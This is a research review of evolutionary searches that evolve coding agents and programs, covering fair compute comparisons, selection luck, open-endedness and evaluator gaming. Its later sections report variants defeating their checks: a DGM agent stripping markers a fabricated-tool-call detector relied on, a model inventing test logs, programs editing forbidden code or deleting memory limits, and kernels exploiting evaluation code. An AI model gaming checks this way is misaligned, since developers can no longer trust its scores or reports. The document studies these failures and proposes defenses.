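Results also depend on how the search divides its tokens. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) gave each circle-packing search 40 million tokens. Searches that produced fewer programs, with a coding agent testing and debugging each one, scored higher than searches that produced many programs quickly.

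### Computation in agent search

Proposals that take few tokens to write are less of an advantage when the search evolves agents, because an independently written agent still has to attempt dozens of tasks before anyone knows whether it is good. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) identifies these tests as the main bottleneck in running time. A fair comparison should therefore match the number of tests or the total cost, not just the tokens used to write agents.

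El and colleagues had the workflow designer ignore all earlier designs, and its workflows did as well on held-out questions as those found with selection. For coding agents, the closest evidence comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. On held-out programming tasks, the starting scaffold scored 81.2%, the best of 96 trial edits scored 82.8%, and a search using HGM's rule for choosing parents reached 85.1%. The best trial edit achieved less than half of the search's gain, but with at most 145 held-out tasks, the difference between 82.8% and 85.1% is only two or three tasks.

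An evolved agent can also use more computation on each task after the search is over. The DGM's best agent writes up to three patches and picks one, so a fair baseline would give the starting agent three attempts too. Gideoni and colleagues included such a baseline in their AIME experiment, asking GPT-4.1 nano each question five or ten times and taking the most common answer. This majority vote beat every scaffold that the standard searches had selected, although those scaffolds could also make up to ten calls per question. Meta Agent Search therefore lost to one of the simplest hand-designed agents, although Hu and colleagues had concluded that it consistently outperforms such agents.

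*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes that rewriting the scaffold can extend the set of tasks a frozen model can solve, whereas more attempts with the same scaffold only bring the model closer to an existing limit. The paper describes an experiment to test this but does not run it.

### Luck in picking the winner

Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each of which truly solves 40% of tasks, and tests each one on 60 tasks. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score, is

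√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true value:

40% + 2.4 × 6.3 ≈ 55%.

The search seems to have gained 15 points even though no agent is better than any other, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. This effect explains much less of the DGM's gain, because only about half of its children were tested on as many as 60 tasks, and the most promising ones were tested on 200.

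Testing the winner on fresh tasks removes the selection bias, so in the example its expected score falls back to 40%. Some of the bias returns if the search tests several finalists on those tasks and keeps the highest scorer.

Adding fresh tasks to the old results removes only part of the luck. With 140 new tasks and the original 60, the winner's expected score is

(60 × 55% + 140 × 40%) / 200 = 44.5%,

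which still overstates its ability by 4.5 points. Running the old tasks again, instead of reusing the results, removes the luck of individual attempts. It doesn't help if the agent's tools happen to suit those particular tasks, because the agent will then do well on them every time.

On Polyglot, for example, the DGM's agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 16.5 points on the full benchmark, which includes those tasks. If its gain on those 50 tasks was the same in the full run, it gained about 14 points on the other 175, which is still a large improvement.

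In other cases, luck accounted for more of the gain. Gideoni and colleagues had the searches select scaffolds on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, with three attempts at each. On AIME 2025, accuracy dropped by more than 10% for every search method, compared with about 5% for majority voting, which no search had selected. Harder questions in 2025 would not explain why the selected scaffolds lost more. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the scaffolds ten times, the scores on the 2024 questions also fell, and the difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared.

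One remedy is to test all candidates briefly and then retest the top fifth more thoroughly. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that this takes half as much testing as evaluating every candidate thoroughly. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

Luck also affects which search method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran the three evolutionary systems 40 times on each task. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each was judged by its best of 40 runs. Extra runs can only raise the best score, so comparing the best of many runs with a single run is unfair. Comparing single runs is also unreliable, which is a problem for the SWE-bench results of SICA and the DGM.

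### Weak starting points and newer models

A weak starting agent has faults that are easy for the search to fix, such as the DGM's crude file editor and the first hyperagent's wrongly formatted reviews. An experienced engineer would probably have fixed these without a search.

A newer model can raise scores by about as much as evolution does. HGM's starting agent solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini before any search, while the DGM's best agent solved 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after its search. This comparison is rough because the agents and the sets of tasks differed. The unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks allow a cleaner one: HGM's search raised the score with GPT-5 mini by 5.3 points, and switching the evolved agent to GPT-5 raised it by another 8.7.

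A better model may not help if the scaffold is poor. In the DGM's transfer tests, a newer Claude model helped the evolved agent but not the base agent, so the contributions of the scaffold and the model can't simply be added together.

A fairer starting point would be a small scaffold without obvious faults, such as mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent that gives the model little more than a command line. If an evolved agent cannot beat mini-SWE-agent with the same model, the search probably only fixed faults in its starting agent.

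Live-SWE-agent tests another alternative to evolution. According to Ren and colleagues' survey, it starts with a minimal scaffold and edits that scaffold while solving a task. It can build tools as it needs them, without an archive or a prior search. If it did as well as an evolved agent with the same model and budget, the evolutionary search would have added little.

Ren and colleagues found that ELITE and HGM nearly tied, which gives some reason to expect this from strong models. However, ELITE carries improvements from one version to the next, so the result casts doubt on the need for scoring but not on the value of inheritance.

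In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so even an agent that solved every task correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

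This has less effect on comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model, because both face the same faulty tests and both can draw on any answers the model has memorized. The DGM's gain of 30 points is therefore more informative than its final score of 50.0%. Comparisons between an older and a newer model are less reliable, since the newer one may have seen more of the answers. The faults that OpenAI found do not affect the DGM agent's improvement on Polyglot, which uses different tasks and tests.

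## How open-ended the archives became

Developers often call these systems open-ended. When Sakana AI announced its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in 2026, it wrote that the Darwin Gödel Machine enables "open-ended continuous self-improvement". That is a stronger claim than saying benchmark scores improved, because a search could raise scores for a few dozen rounds and then produce only variations on what its archive already holds.

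### What open-ended means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for a particular observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer sees the artifacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the expected value. The two conditions are:

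- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops watching will therefore find later artifacts increasingly hard to predict, while one who keeps watching will get better at predicting any given artifact. A television showing random noise isn't novel once the viewer has learned that every pixel is random. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, the pictures are novel but not learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

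Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse that can't understand them or a superintelligent alien that already knows the principles. Hughes and colleagues also allow for finite open-endedness, which lasts only up to some time horizon.

Nobody seems to have measured such prediction errors for an archive of agents, but four looser questions can be answered:

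- Do new kinds of variant keep appearing?
- Do later variants depend on earlier ones?
- Does progress continue when the run is extended?
- Can the system change its own tasks and its rule for choosing parents?

| System | Length of run | Tasks | Rule for choosing parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | 20–30 generations | Fixed | Fixed |
| Meta Agent Search | 25–30 designs | Fixed | None, as the designer reads the whole archive |
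| ShinkaEvolve | 30–150 generations | Fixed | Fixed |
| DGM | 80 children | Fixed | Fixed |
| HGM | 8,000 test runs, or about 220 agents under its growth rule | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | 100 iterations, and 200 more in a follow-up | Fixed | Fixed, except in preliminary trials |

These runs are very short for a claim about endless novelty.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's family tree

The archive from the DGM's SWE-bench run is good evidence that later agents depended on earlier ones. Agent 24, which introduced simple text replacement, became the ancestor of a large group of later agents. Some features also required others. For example, showing the model its earlier patches would have been pointless before an edit made it write more than one patch.

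It is less clear that new kinds of agent kept appearing. Zhang and colleagues list memory, self-reflection and debate between agents among the building blocks people had already designed by hand. Combining several attempts was also familiar, since one of AFlow's hand-designed baselines did this. Text replacement is the find-and-replace command of an ordinary text editor, and AlphaEvolve's engineers built it into their edit format.

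An experienced engineer could probably have predicted most of these improvements, so for them the archive was learnable but not very novel. A beginner might find more of it new.

Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code that people can't follow. An archive of such code would no longer be open-ended for human observers by the definition of Hughes and colleagues, however novel the code was.

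Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving the agents, so the tree is at most evidence of open-endedness over 80 iterations.

### What archives have been shown to do

Discussions of open-endedness often treat three claims as one: that an archive helps a search escape local optima, that the archive stays diverse, and that it keeps producing novelty indefinitely. The first has the best evidence.

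*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) compares ten greedy runs with identical settings. Some improved steadily, while others stopped improving early because the model could not write an edit that beat the best program so far. An archive gives a stuck search other programs to work from. The DGM did better than its greedy version, though Gupta and colleagues found no reliable advantage from larger archives on maths problems. Starting several greedy runs and keeping the best is another way around local optima, since runs with the same settings can end differently.

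The evidence for lasting diversity is weaker, and several studies found that diversity declined. None of the systems ran long enough to support a claim of endless novelty.

### How ShinkaEvolve rejects near-duplicates

One way to keep an archive varied is to refuse programs that are too similar to those already in it. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, do this before running a new program:

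1. An embedding model turns the editable part of the code into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The system compares this vector with those of the other programs on the same island. For vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is a · b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
3. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 18 degrees, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, the system rejects it.

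The language model's judgement is useful in principle because changing one sign or constant may barely affect the vector but completely change what the program does.

ShinkaEvolve needed few samples compared with the thousands that AlphaEvolve typically uses:

| Task | Generations | Result reported by Lange and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | 150 | Better than AlphaEvolve's packing |
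| Agent scaffolds for AIME 2024 | 75 | Better than hand-designed scaffolds, including majority voting |
| Ten programming contests | 50 per contest | About 2.3% better on average than the solutions it started from |
| A training rule that spreads work across the parts of a language model | 30 | Consistently better than a widely used rule |

The scaffold result did not hold up in the later experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, where majority voting beat the scaffolds that ShinkaEvolve selected.

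On circle packing, Lange and colleagues found that rejecting near-duplicates by vector similarity alone improved the search substantially. Adding the language model as a judge helped only slightly. Of the rules they compared for choosing parents, one like the DGM's, which favours programs with high scores and few children, did best. Always editing the best program worked well at first but soon levelled off, and always editing the original program did worst.

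This filter saves evaluations, but it can't supply new ideas if the model doesn't generate any. In the programming contests, ShinkaEvolve's changes often stayed close to the starting solution, and Lange and colleagues suspect that the search may overfit to it. They describe "true open-endedness", in which a system generates its own objectives, as a goal for future work.

### Loss of diversity and plateaus

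El and colleagues found that agents with different code may still behave alike, especially when the workflow designer read only the best earlier designs. Coverage, the share of questions that at least one workflow answered correctly, was highest when the designer read only the original seeds. Their similarity measure compares scores on the training questions, which makes high-scoring workflows look more alike than they are, but a second measure showed similar trends.

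Even if an archive stays diverse, the search may not use that diversity. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that many promising early directions in tree-shaped archives survive only as "temporary diversity" and add nothing to long-term progress. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that the DGM and HGM use the archive only as a leaderboard for choosing what to test or edit next. They designed their cross-lineage edits to correct this.

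The mutation operator itself can reduce variety. Gurkan and colleagues ran chains of mutations without selection, and the number of new programs usually levelled off within 50 to 100 steps. In one example, the model spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. Models with reasoning turned on produced more variety than the same models without it.

Gurkan and colleagues contrast this with Digital Red Queen, a system in which competing programs converged in behaviour but not in code. A filter that compares code, like ShinkaEvolve's, could miss this kind of convergence.

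Less diversity doesn't necessarily mean lower scores. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 72,000 candidates written by 15 models on eight tasks. The most successful searches made frequent small improvements and gradually narrowed in on good solutions. How novel the candidates were did not predict the final score. The searches lasted only 30 generations and chose parents from the top fifth of the population, so weak but unusual candidates had little chance to prove useful. Still, the result suggests that optimising for a benchmark may encourage the narrowing that open-ended search is supposed to avoid.

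Longer runs often stop improving. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that long runs of research agents levelled off at very different scores and stayed within "idea basins", or groups of related ideas. It proposes starting new branches with the agent's existing files but a cleared context, so that earlier conversation doesn't influence the next attempt.

A fixed search procedure may also cause plateaus. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) compares methods for speeding up a low-level computing routine over 100 iterations. OpenEvolve and Hyperagents tended to level off when their selection or mutation strategy stopped producing useful candidates. The paper's own system, AEvo, could revise the search procedure and made further gains after a plateau. This result comes from one task in a test by AEvo's developers, but it suggests that a model can sometimes still produce improvements after the search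 has plateaued.

### The case for open-ended search

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that an ambitious goal can be a poor guide to the steps that lead to it, because those steps may look nothing like the goal. The standard example is Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. Visitors could start from anyone's published image and follow whatever interested them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) shows a Picbreeder lineage in which a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car.

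Earlier experiments failed to evolve known Picbreeder images by rewarding similarity to the target. Adding quality-diversity search helped, which supports Stanley and Lehman's argument, but gradient descent also worked well when researchers specified the structure of the image-generating network in advance.

Jeff Clune, a senior author of the DGM paper, applies the argument to AI development. In science, a discovery can provide tools that speed up later discoveries, and the DGM paper aims for agents that improve in the same cumulative way. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues extend this goal to the mechanisms that produce novelty. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models make this more practical because training on human data gives them some sense of what people find interesting. Earlier searches had trouble telling interesting novelty from meaningless novelty.

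Earle and colleagues tested this by replacing Picbreeder's visitors with models that can interpret images. Ten agents shared an archive and had no target image. In each session, an agent chose parents from 15 images per generation and published one image after 20 generations. Random mutation produced the images, so the experiment tested the models' choices rather than their ability to write changes.

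The researchers judged the human archive to be more diverse and evocative, with bigger leaps between published images. They also measured how much the images varied in appearance and in the meaning of their captions.

| Who chose the images | Spread by appearance | Spread by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Models with the default prompt | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Models with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |

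By these measures, the default models produced hardly more variety than random choice. Giving them different personalities increased the variety but also added more nondescript, noisy images to the archive. Removing the fixed objective was therefore not enough for the models to match what people had done, although breeding images is very different from developing agents.

### Limits of a fixed model, benchmark and outer loop

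Hughes and colleagues summarise four conditions that Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution. The DGM meets some of them:

| Condition | In the DGM |
|---|---|
| Individuals must meet a minimal criterion to reproduce | Met, since a child must run and be able to edit code |
| New individuals create new opportunities to meet the criterion | Not met, since the benchmark stays the same |
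| Individuals decide how to interact with the world | Partly met, since agents choose how to solve tasks but o1 proposes their improvements |
| The representation does not limit complexity | Met in principle, since Python can express any computation |

In practice, changing an agent's code can improve a frozen model's performance only up to a point, and Zhang and colleagues say the model limits the DGM. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data can't be endlessly novel to an observer who has learned that data. But they add that the model's context can change, and that it could in principle combine ideas in an open-ended way if something external checked the results. An archive and an evaluator provide this kind of setup, so frozen weights don't rule out open-endedness by definition.

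A benchmark sets a more definite limit. Yu and colleagues describe their algorithm-design system as open-ended, but they ran it for 100 steps and scored each algorithm by

(f₀ − f_T) / (f₀ − f*),

where f₀ is the starting value, f_T is the best value found and f* is the known optimum. The score can't exceed 1, so an algorithm that always reaches the optimum has nothing left to gain from it. The DGM similarly can't reward an agent for solving more than all of its benchmark tasks.

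The agents cannot change the outer loop, which maintains the archive and chooses parents. If an agent in the DGM wrote a better way to search, the system would still use the original one.

### Evolving tasks alongside agents

Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve with the agents, so that the system isn't tied to one objective. Two earlier systems did something similar, but they also trained the agents' weights. POET paired each agent with an environment, changed the environments over time and sometimes moved agents between them. Some agents crossed terrain that they could not learn to cross through direct training. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent, trained on tasks chosen from about 25 billion variants for how much it could learn from them.

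Hughes and colleagues say that POET must plateau once its agents can cross every type of terrain POET can represent. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to limits in both the tasks and the agent's network. Changing the tasks can therefore extend progress without making it endless.

Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is closer to the frozen-model systems. It uses a language model with fixed weights to propose increasingly difficult tasks, and it keeps a library of skills that have passed a check. Later skills can build on earlier ones, but the game still limits what the agent can learn.

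Competition can also supply new challenges, because better opponents make the task harder without anyone writing a new benchmark. In Digital Red Queen, which Sakana AI developed with MIT, language models write programs that fight each other in Core War, a game set in a simulated computer. Populations with different starting programs converged on similar all-round strategies, even though they kept facing new opponents.

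Coding agents would need a steady supply of tasks that are difficult but solvable, with tests that identify correct solutions. Even people find such tests hard to write, as the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified show.

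## Where variants gamed their evaluators

The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified reject some correct solutions, which lowers every agent's score. A test that accepts a wrong solution can do more harm in an evolutionary search, because a variant can score well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and the search then builds further variants on it.

AI systems gamed their evaluators before language models existed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to an earlier collection from evolutionary computation, presents 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts by the researchers involved. In one anecdote, a video-game agent appeared to succeed by triggering drug-induced hallucinations in the game. Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models can make such failures worse. They selected the anecdotes,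 so the collection can't show how common gaming is. They also note that most such stories circulate only informally, so the published record is probably incomplete.

### How selection spreads an exploit

An exploit, unlike a lucky result, inflates a variant's score every time the search tests that variant. The exploit is part of the variant's text, so the variant's children inherit it.

Suppose an archive holds ten agents, none of which has children yet. All ten really solve 40% of their tasks, but one contains an exploit that makes the evaluator record 90%. Under the DGM's rule for choosing parents, that agent has a 29% chance of being the next parent, compared with 8% for each of the others. If its first child keeps the exploit, there is a 38% chance that one of the two is chosen next, although neither solves more tasks than the others.

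A search that always edits the highest-scoring variant is more vulnerable, because it will pick the agent with the exploit every time and reject any genuine improvement that scores below 90%. An archive at least keeps lineages without the exploit available.

Exploits don't need to be common to cause trouble. If each of 500 variants has an independent 1% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one does is

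1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the underlying problem as a gap between two quantities. Let r\* be the value of an output to the developers and r̃ the score it receives. The gap is

Δ = r\* − r̃.

The search selects on r̃ alone, so it will favour an output with a high score even if r\* is low. Wang and colleagues distinguish exploits that take advantage of what a score rewards, such as longer answers or made-up reasoning, from tampering with the tests, logs or tools used for scoring. They write mainly about models that learn through training, but selection among scaffolds also depends only on the score.

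Neither kind requires an intention to cheat. A model may make a mistake at random, and the search will keep the mistake if it raises the score, as it would a useful change. The code and scores show what a change did, but usually not why the model wrote it.

### Invented test results in the DGM

To use a tool, a model normally writes a formal request, and the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result. Zhang and colleagues found that when its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to write both the request and a plausible result as ordinary text, so no tool ran. In one example from a Django task, the invented output listed six tests that all passed in 0.001 seconds. The model then explained that this speed was expected because the tests only imitated the database program.

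The invented results were harmful because they stayed in the agent's context, and it later treated its changes as tested. Sakana AI describes the model as faking a log and writes that it "seems to know it should run the unit tests", but the log isn't enough to show that. A model that has just read many pages of genuine tool output may simply continue the pattern.

So far this was a model error, not evaluator gaming. SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished patch, so an invented log could not make a failing patch pass.

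Zhang and colleagues then made the problem itself the target of a search. They had the scaffold write special markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated the log would probably copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a made-up tool call. An agent could earn up to two points per task:

- Up to one point depended on whether the log was free of made-up tool use.
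- If it was, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model.

The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks. The researchers argue that three were enough because an agent that invents tool use on one task is likely to do so on others. The search ran for 150 iterations, and most other settings were the same as in the main experiments.

Agent 96 scored 1.67, the average an agent would get with two points on two tasks and one on the third. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies. One was to delete text about a tool call when the agent determined that the call never happened.

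Zhang and colleagues count agent 96 as a partial solution that did not game the score. This seems fair, since its filter deletes invented results before they can mislead the agent. But the filter doesn't stop the model from inventing results, and it removes the text that the detector looks for. A filter that hid this text from the detector but left it in the agent's context would get the same score without helping the agent.

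Agent 114 reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers from its log, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but it no longer had any markers to copy, so the detector missed the invented calls.

The code change looks like ordinary tidying. It replaces the markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result, and a comment in the code describes it that way. The code therefore doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector or just preferred a neater format. Either way, the model broke an explicit instruction, and the evaluator gave it a perfect score.

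While the agents edited themselves, they could not see the code that checked for invented tool use. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when this code was visible, but they give no counts. Hiding the code gave only partial protection, because the check relied on markers that the agent could remove from its own code.

### A memory-saving program that saved no memory

The clearest example of an accidental error that selection rewarded comes from a search for ways to save memory. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a KV cache, which can take up as much memory as the model's weights when the prompt is long. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that decide which parts of the cache to discard. A frozen Qwen model wrote the changes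 to these programs.

In two of four runs, the best program appeared to discard 88% of the cache but scored 95.6 on a benchmark of tasks with long prompts, compared with 95.7 for the model with the full cache. Poudel and colleagues found the small gap suspicious, so they checked which tokens the two programs had kept and found that both had kept all of them.

The original code sorted the tokens by importance and selected the top ones. A mutation dropped the selection step, so the program returned the whole list, and the evaluator never checked its length. When the researchers restored the missing step, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best policy from the project scored 84.6.

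Poudel and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the change is a few missing characters, a common kind of mistake. It spread because it raised the program's score, while most mistakes lower the score and soon disappear from the search.

The same fault appeared in a run of 1,500 iterations, this time in code that the model was not supposed to edit. Comments in the starting file marked the part it was allowed to edit, and the selection step was outside that part. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored about 90.7, close to the 91.2 that the project's best policy scored at the same compression level. At iteration 1,264, a program without the selection step replaced it as the best, with the same score as the full cache.

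OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the comments, and the software that applied the model's edits did not reject changes outside the block they marked. The search also did not keep the valid program from iteration 1,073, so the false winner displaced one of its best real results.

### Exploits in simulators, GPU code and mathematics

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve to ten problems in computer systems research. They describe exploits in four of them:

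| Problem | What the program should do | How it got a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | Send data between clouds at low cost | Left out part of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90% |
| Expert balancing | Spread the work of a model's "experts" (specialised parts) evenly across chips | Gave zero weight to 97% of the experts |
| PRISM | Assign models to GPUs without exceeding their memory | Deleted the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on |
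| Multi-agent design | Improve how several agents work together | Skipped one stage of the evaluation |

In the first two cases, the program broke a requirement that any engineer would take for granted. The evaluator did not enforce that a data transfer should include all the data. The memory limit was explicit, but the program could edit the code that enforced it.

A better-known case became public in February 2025, when Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia GPUs. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. It had published the kernels, so outsiders could test some of them, and they found that the speedups were not real. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct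 results.

Georgiev and colleagues met similar loopholes in their mathematical work with AlphaEvolve. One source of trouble was a condition that had to hold everywhere but that the verifier checked only at selected points. For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is exactly zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere else, so it passes.

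Mathematics has a remedy that most agent benchmarks lack. If the function's slope never exceeds L in size and the verifier checks points a distance h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below zero between two points where it isn't negative. A verifier that requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every checked point therefore accepts only valid functions, though it may reject some valid ones.

When the evaluator is a model, a search can exploit its mistakes. Rainbow Teaming, a system from 2024, uses MAP-Elites to evolve prompts that provoke unsafe answers, which helps developers find and fix a model's weaknesses. In one version, a safety classifier scored the answers. The resulting prompts did well according to that classifier but less well according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search had partly adapted to the classifier's mistakes. Comparing two judges in this way can't reveal mistakes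 that both of them make.

### How often variants game their evaluators

Of these studies, only the one by Ishibashi and colleagues counts suspected exploits among the variants. They ran their circle-packing searches with coding agents on a system called Vesper. After a program receives its score, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If this agent flags a program as an exploit, Vesper does not use it as a parent.

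They ran each condition twice. The stronger model was GPT-5.2-Codex and the weaker one GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. In some runs, the agents could also query a database of earlier programs and their results.

| Model | Database | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score with detector | Best valid score without detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
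| Weaker | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| Weaker | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The number of programs is from the runs with the detector.

Without the detector, some exploits in searches with the stronger model scored above ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues ignored all scores above 3 when they reported the best result. This cutoff could not have excluded a valid packing, because the total area of the circles can't exceed that of the square, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88.

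They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The difference between the two models is too large to be chance, but it comes from only one task and two models. The detector also used the weaker model in every condition, so that model judged its own programs and might have missed exploits it did not recognise. But the weaker model's searches never recorded an impossible score even without the detector, which suggests that it rarely or never exploited the evaluator in an obvious way.

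Access to the evaluator may matter as much as capability. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran the stronger model in OpenEvolve, where it had to write each program in a single reply and couldn't run code or look through files. None of the roughly 1,500 programs it wrote per run received an impossible score. In Vesper, the same model could read the evaluator's code and try out its ideas. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

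The 7.8% and 16.6% are rates of suspected gaming, since nobody reports checking the detector's results against human judgement. The detector may have flagged legitimate programs and missed subtle exploits. With only two runs per condition, chance could also explain much of the difference between the two rates.

The share of runs with a false winner can be much higher than the share of variants that game the evaluator. Poudel and colleagues report invalid winners in two of the four runs that tested diversity settings. The sample is small and the evaluator had a known flaw, but the result shows that a single dropped step can decide the outcome of a run.

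### Rules for outputs and limits on edits

Poudel and colleagues responded to the false winners by adding rules for the output. In the simplest version, a program must return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates and no positions outside the prompt. The evaluator checks these rules at every stage and marks any program that breaks them as invalid instead of giving it a low score. This closes the loophole and adds almost no overhead.

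Such rules only help against faults that somebody has thought of. After the expert-balancing exploit, Cheng and colleagues required at least one copy of every expert, but a program might satisfy this rule and still neglect the experts in some other way. They recommend combining several measures, such as correctness and efficiency, with tests designed to provoke cheating. A known upper limit on the score is also useful, but it would not catch an exploit that raises the score by a believable amount.

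Another option is to restrict what the model can edit. Cheng and colleagues saw more frequent and subtler gaming when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it could only make small edits, though they don't report how often it happened. They recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They argue that the program in the PRISM case could not have deleted the memory limit under small edits, because the limit can be placed outside the editable block.

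The cache experiments cast doubt on this argument. Those runs also used OpenEvolve with small edits, and a mutation still changed code outside the marked block. Small edits therefore protect the evaluator only if the software rejects every edit outside that block. Poudel and colleagues recommend enforcing the limit in the software and also stating it in the prompt.

They also suggest using a stronger model, which they expect to respect such limits more reliably. Ishibashi and colleagues found more suspected exploits with a stronger model, which seems to contradict this. Both could be right, since a stronger model may drop fewer steps by accident but be better at finding flaws in an evaluator it can access.

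Limits on edits can't stop exploits that use only the permitted code. For example, a program that is allowed to decide how experts share the work can ignore most of them without changing any other code. Such limits also suit agents less well than task programs, because the DGM is meant to let an agent rewrite itself. In the experiment with invented tool calls, the agent's own code wrote the markers that the detector needed. Recording tool calls outside the agent would have prevented it from tampering with the records.

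### Hidden checks and held-out tests

Hiding the evaluator's code makes it harder to write a change that targets a particular check. The DGM experiment suggests that this reduces gaming but doesn't prevent it. An accidental exploit, like the dropped selection step in the cache programs, doesn't depend on seeing the check.

Hiding more information may also slow the search. Cheng and colleagues varied how much feedback the model received on a cloud-scheduling problem. The search reduced costs by 7.7% with only the overall cost as feedback, by 13.0% with details of the five worst scenarios added, and by 10.2% with a full breakdown. The researchers attribute the smaller reduction with the full breakdown to overfitting. Designers may therefore have to accept some risk of gaming to get a better search.

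Held-out tests can reveal a variant that works only on the tasks used in the search. In the same scheduling problem, a search that used only one pattern of available machines produced programs that did worse on other workloads. Including more varied patterns reduced this drop in performance. The DGM's test on a second benchmark was a similar check.

But new tasks don't help if the exploit works on them too. The search was guided by a small sample of the benchmark, yet the cache programs that discarded nothing scored 95.6 on the full benchmark. A program that keeps the whole cache will also do well on new questions, because its answers are as good as the uncompressed model's. A held-out test therefore needs both new tasks and an independent way to check the result.

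### A second agent and a human reader

A second agent can serve as a detector, looking for exploits that no fixed rule describes. In Vesper, no impossible score appeared among the accepted programs when the detector was on, so it seems to have caught the blatant cases. The detector also used part of the token budget, and with the stronger model, searches with the detector produced about a quarter fewer programs than searches without it.

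It is unclear whether the detector was worth the tokens it used. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the search with the stronger model, but their best valid scores don't show this. The score was the same with and without the detector when the search had no database, and slightly lower with the detector when it had one. They attribute the weaker model's lower scores with the detector to its token use. This is doubtful, because searches with the detector produced only three to nine fewer programs per run, and two runs can easily differ by chance.

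The equal scores are surprising if exploits take over a search as easily as the earlier example suggests. One possible explanation is that Vesper draws 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs and keeps five islands, which gave lineages without exploits a chance to continue. A search may also find its best valid program before the first serious exploit appears. On a problem with exact scores and a known limit, removing impossible results at the end may be enough. A coding agent's score of 60% could be real or the result of an exploit, so keeping suspect variants from becoming parents is more important there.

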